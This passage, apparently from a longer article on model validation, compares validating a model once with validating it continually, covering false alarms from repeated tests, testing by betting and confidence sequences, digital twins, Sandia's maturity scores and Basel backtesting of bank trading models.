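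A tester who plans exactly 20 tests can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by running each at the 0.25% level, but this reduces each test's power. In the earlier example with 32 measurements, the chance of detecting an error of 5 falls from 81% to 42%. The tester will still almost certainly detect a persistent error within 20 tests, but it will take 2.4 tests on average instead of 1.2. Someone who intends to monitor a model indefinitely can't use this method, because they have no fixed number of tests to divide the 5% among.

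False alarms also build up when a tester keeps adding to one set of data and checks it after each addition. They build up more slowly because successive checks share most of their data. If the tester checks the running average at the 5% level after each of 20 equal batches, a correct model fails at some point about 25% of the time. With most common tests, a correct hypothesis is certain to fail eventually if the tester never stops checking, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

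*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Psychologists usually hope to reject the hypothesis they are testing, so they gain by collecting data until they can. A modeller who wants a model to pass an ordinary significance test gains by stopping early, while the model is still passing. An equivalence test requires strong evidence for a pass, so there the modeller gains by collecting data until the model passes.

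### Betting against a model

Testers can avoid this problem by treating each test as a bet at odds set by the model. Shafer (2019) proposed this in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, and a revised version appeared in 2021 as *Testing by Betting*. The bettor starts with one unit of play money and never risks more than they have. If the model's probabilities are right, every bet is fair and no strategy makes money on average. If the bettor makes a lot of money, they have either been lucky or found a fault in the model.

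Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and a bettor thinks 0.6 is closer to the truth. The bettor stakes a fifth of their capital on rain each day at even odds. A wet day multiplies the capital by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 60 wet days in 100, the capital is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, times its starting value. If rain continues at the same rate for another 100 days, the capital grows to about 56 times its starting value.

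Against a correct model, the bettor's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. Because the bets are fair, the bettor's average final capital can't be more than the 1 they started with. If they reached 20 more than one time in 20, those successes alone would push the average above 1. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. A tester can therefore check the capital every day for years, reject the model if the capital ever reaches 20, and still have no more than a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model. In the example, the tester would not reject the model at a capital of 7.5 but would at 56.

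Shafer imagines a sceptic who doubts a weather forecaster and bets each day against whatever the forecaster chooses to predict, such as rainfall or temperature. The sceptic doesn't need a plan for the whole series and only has to declare each bet before the outcome. Turning $1 into $1,000 in a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster. A second team can take over the monitoring by betting the capital the first team left.

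An ordinary test at the 5% level is equivalent to a bet that pays 20 times the stake if the model fails the test and nothing if it passes. Someone who stakes one unit on each of 20 tests and sees one failure has paid 20 and received 20, so the failure is no evidence against the model. If they instead stake all their money on the first test and the model passes, they have nothing left and can't profit from later evidence, however strong. Ramdas and Grünwald's group call this "betting the farm" and choose bets that avoid it.

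Testing by betting can also require less data. Ramdas and Wang compared two ways of testing a probability of 0.5 against 0.6, with a target error rate of 5% in each direction. A test with a fixed sample needed 280 trials. A test that stopped when the capital reached 20 or fell to 0.05 needed about 139 on average, whichever probability was right. It averaged about 235 when the true probability was 0.55. A single run can still last longer than 280 trials. The lower limit lets the tester stop when the bettor is losing, but someone monitoring a model in use has to carry on.

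### When the bettor loses money

A bettor's losses do not necessarily support the model. The table shows the capital of two bettors who each start with 1 and bet against a model that gives an event a probability of 0.5.

| Events | Capital of a bettor who backs 0.6 | Capital of a bettor who backs 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 60 in 100 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 120 in 200 | 56 | 20 |
| 550 in 1,000 | 0.87 | 150 |

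With 550 events in 1,000, the data are strong evidence against the model. Yet the bettor who backs 0.6 has lost money, because 0.6 is too high by about as much as the model's probability is too low. Low capital shows only that the model did better than that alternative. Shafer advises a tester whose bet loses to try a rather different one next time.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, a comment on Shafer's paper, asks for real examples in which the aims of a study justify the chosen betting score over countless others. In validation, the users' tolerance for error can partly justify the choice, since the tester can bet on the smallest error that would matter to them. Greenland also asks for examples in which the assumptions about how the data arise are uncertain, and this uncertainty is harder to deal with. If wet days come in clusters, a bettor can build up large winnings by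 betting that tomorrow will be like today, even if the model is right that exactly half of all days are wet. Users who care only about the number of wet days would then reject a model that serves them well.

### Limits on the error at every check

Users usually want to know how wrong a model might be, which the bettor's capital does not measure. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true value, but *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that its guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If a tester calculates a new interval every day, some will eventually miss the true value.

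A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can keep recalculating the interval and use the data to decide when to stop, without raising the error rate.

Testers can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a separate bettor against each possible value of the probability. They exclude a value when the bettor against it has at least 20 times the starting money. The bettor against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that amount. Since nobody knows which alternative to back, each bettor can divide the starting money evenly among all probabilities from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the resulting intervals.

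| Events | Ordinary 95% interval, for one planned check | 95% confidence sequence, for any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| 120 in 200 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| 1,200 in 2,000 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

The intervals are wider because they have to stay valid whenever someone checks them. Dividing the money among different probabilities also reduces the winnings. After 120 events in 200 trials, a bettor against 0.5 who divides the money has 4.9 times the starting stake, compared with 56 times for someone who happened to back 0.6 from the start.

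After 2,000 trials, the tester can conclude that the model's probability of 0.5 is between 0.06 and 0.14 too low. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.15 has good reason to keep using the model, and someone who can tolerate only 0.05 should stop. Neither could have decided after 200 trials. A confidence sequence can therefore provide evidence that a model is good enough, which a bettor's losses cannot.

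Like an equivalence test, comparing a confidence sequence with a tolerance also protects useful models from rejection for trivial errors. If the true probability were 0.501, a bettor who backed exactly that value would typically reach the rejection threshold of 20 after about 1.5 million trials, but a tester who used the tolerance would keep the model.

Exact confidence sequences need strong assumptions, such as known limits on how large a measurement can be. Yes-or-no events have such limits, but many physical measurements do not. The intervals in the table also assume that the probability stays the same throughout.

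### When the world changes

A long record of success can make a later change harder to detect. Suppose the rain model is correct for 500 days, while the bettor bets as if the probability of rain were 0.6. The bettor's capital will typically have fallen to about 0.00004. If the climate then shifts and the probability of rain becomes 0.6, the bettor will need about 660 more days to reach 20. A bettor who started with new capital on the day of the change would need only about 150.

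The tester can reduce the delay by dividing the starting money into 20 equal shares and starting to bet with a new share each month. A share that starts at the time of the change has to grow 400-fold to bring the total to 20, which takes about 300 days. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds because the total is an average of fair bets. Testers who use only the cumulative record may keep trusting a model long after it has stopped working.

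### Validation by the people who use the model

Many organisations validate models continually without calculating error rates, as in system dynamics, with its confidence-building tests. Besides tests of behaviour, the textbook section *Tests for Building Confidence in Models* covers tests of structure, which draw on the knowledge of experienced staff, and tests of learning, which check whether people understand their organisation better after using the model.

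Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, objected that system dynamics lacked formal, objective tests. Barlas and Carpenter replied in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models* (1987) and developed the argument in a better-known article in 1990. They say the critics assume that knowledge is an objective picture of reality and that formal tests can establish it. They prefer a more recent philosophical view that knowledge is "socially justified belief". On this view, people can judge a model to be valid but can never prove it, and they validate it partly through conversation.

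They don't conclude that formal tests are useless, and in one respect their standard is stricter than a purely statistical test. The equations in a system dynamics model are claims about causes, so each equation has to make sense as well as the output. A single absurd equation would refute the model even if its output matched the data.

Barlas and Carpenter have a good answer to critics who demand proof, but a weaker one to critics who want tests that a bad model would probably fail. A company's managers might all agree on a model of their market and then lose money by following it. Their agreement is evidence for the model only to the extent that they would have objected to a bad one. If managers would endorse 90% of good models and 60% of bad ones, their endorsement multiplies the odds that a model is good by only 1.5.

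### Scoring the work behind a simulation

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, developed a more formal method of repeated assessment. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, score six aspects of a simulation project from 0 to 3:

- how closely the simulation represents the shape and parts of the system
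- how well it represents the physics and materials
- whether the program is correct
- how large its numerical errors are
- how thoroughly the team has compared it with experiments
- how thoroughly the team has studied its uncertainties

A score of 0 means the team has relied mainly on personal judgement. A score of 3 requires formal assessment, nearly all of it by independent reviewers. Teams can repeat the scoring to track their progress.

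In one example, a project scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The team then studies the uncertainties and finds that variation in weld strength has a large effect. The study raises the last score to 1 without making the predictions more accurate. Users who learn about the welds might reasonably trust the predictions less. Oberkampf and colleagues say users often mistake a higher score for greater accuracy. The scores measure the work that has gone into a simulation, so someone still has to decide separately whether its predictions are good enough.

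They also advise against combining the six scores, though they found that managers wanted a summary. As a compromise, they suggest reporting the lowest, average and highest scores. For the original project these are 0, 0.8 and 2. The average alone would not show that the team had done almost nothing about numerical errors or uncertainty.

Six years later, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, reported that assessments still varied considerably in approach and rigour, despite two rounds of changes to the method. A project's score might therefore rise because a more lenient team did the scoring. They also worried that the assessments seemed to have little impact. In response, they developed a more consistent procedure and training for the experts who run the assessments.

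### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one system, such as a pump or a bridge, that engineers keep up to date with data from that system. In a 2024 report on digital twins, the US National Academies said their validation has to be continual because the system, the data, the model and the decisions it informs can all change. Engineers might correctly validate a pump's twin at installation but find the twin unreliable a year later because the pump's bearings have worn.

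Because engineers keep adjusting a digital twin, they should save each forecast before the next update and allow for false alarms over the twin's whole life. The method in *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) limits false alarms within one set of tests. If engineers ran such a set every week on new, independent data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct twin would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. They could avoid this by using betting tests or confidence sequences.

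### Banks' trading models

Regulators require continual validation in banking. Under the Basel Committee's current international rules, a bank that uses its own model to calculate how much capital it needs to cover trading losses must keep testing that model. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The bank counts how many times its actual loss exceeded the forecast over the latest 250 trading days (about a year).

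Up to four such days bring no penalty. With five to nine, the regulator raises a multiplier in the capital calculation by 13% to 28%. With ten or more, the regulator raises it by a third and presumes that the model is faulty.

If losses beyond the forecast occur independently, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year, which brings a penalty. Over ten years, it has a 68% chance of at least one penalty. If losses exceed a model's forecasts twice as often as they should, the model still avoids a penalty in about 44% of years. Because both kinds of error are this common, raising the capital requirement after one bad year is more sensible than withdrawing the model.

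A betting test would produce fewer false alarms but take longer. Suppose a bettor bet that losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, rather than the model's 1%. If the model was correct, the bettor would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. If 2% was right, the bettor would typically take about 765 trading days, or three years, to get there. Regulators who want to find faulty models sooner have to accept more false alarms.

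A bank could pass validation every year by forecasting enormous losses, but the rules would then require it to hold more capital, which gives it a reason not to make its model too cautious. Most validation schemes have no such incentive, and modellers often face no penalty for making a model more likely to pass.

### Confidence and warranted confidence

Continual validation may increase users' confidence without giving them good reason for it. According to Lane, Saul Gass argued in a 1983 paper that confidence is a judgement by a model's users, not a property of the model. Users can have too much confidence or too little. Lane also mentions the 1977 paper *Why won't anyone believe us?*, which discussed why large simulations had so little influence on public policy.

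Even experts may not base their confidence in a model on tests. In *Should I trust that model?*, Snow, who has developed and used models of how farmland loses nutrients to the environment, supports quantitative testing but says the results have "very little to do with my confidence". That confidence fluctuates and depends on things like who wrote the software and how often the model gives a surprising result. By the time Snow can say how far to trust a model, the reasons have become hard to put into words.

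Some of these reasons are sensible. If a surprising result makes sense on investigation, the model has in effect passed an informal test. Formal tests are also limited in this field because experimenters usually measure patches of 1 to 100 square metres, while farmers and officials care about areas 10,000 times larger, where direct measurement is impossible. Modellers therefore need some judgement. But other people can't easily check a judgement the modeller can't explain, and Snow has seen users trust a modelling expert instead of trying to understand the model. Thorough documentation helps because it lets an independent expert look for mistakes.

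A model's users can test their confidence in it by recording that confidence before each prediction. Suppose they say they are 90% sure that each of 50 predictions will be accurate enough. If their confidence is justified, about 45 should be. If only 35 are, a bettor who had put the chance at 70%, and bet at odds set by the users' 90%, would have multiplied their money about 2,200-fold. The users were clearly overconfident, even if the model is still worth using. A single validation before the model goes into use can't provide this check.

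### Choosing between them

The table summarises the main differences.

| | Validating once | Validating continually |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model good enough for this use? | Is the model still good enough? |
| Verdict | Pass or fail on a particular date | An estimate or record that changes with new results |
| Effect of a failure | Nobody uses the model until it passes | Users investigate, restrict the model or repair it |
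| How long the result holds | Until the system, the model or its use changes | Until the next check |
| Who decides | A named reviewer or regulator | Users and monitors, sometimes under a regulator's rules |

Validating once makes it clear who is responsible. A reviewer signs a decision on a known date, and if the model later causes harm, investigators can ask what the reviewer knew. When many people monitor a model, each may assume that someone else will act on a bad result. A single validation also makes it easier to settle the criteria in advance. People who have relied on a model for years may be tempted to relax the tolerance when the model starts to fail.

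Validating once is often cheaper, especially when the system doesn't change. The National Research Council suggests that a cautious team might approve its falling-ball model only for basketballs, baseballs and bowling balls dropped from 10 to 60 metres. A bolder team might include any ball whose size and density lie between those of the tested balls, such as a softball. Gravity and air resistance will be the same next year, so repeating the tests would waste money. The team would need new tests only if someone wanted to use the model outside the approved range. But the council notes that nobody has found a rigorous way to define how close a new use must be to the tested ones, so choosing the range still takes judgement.

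Continual validation compares a model's predictions with events, but the events some models predict, such as reactor accidents, rarely if ever happen. In other cases, users change the outcome by acting on the prediction. If a model forecasts a sharp fall in groundwater and officials respond by restricting pumping, the fall may not happen. The forecast will then look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the restrictions.

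Continual validation is more useful when the system changes and results arrive often, as with a worn pump or a bank's trading. Even then, it works best after an initial validation. The Basel rules require a bank to get its model approved before using it, and they set the penalties for later failures in advance. The approval makes someone responsible for the decision to use the model, and daily comparisons with results can show when that decision should be reviewed.
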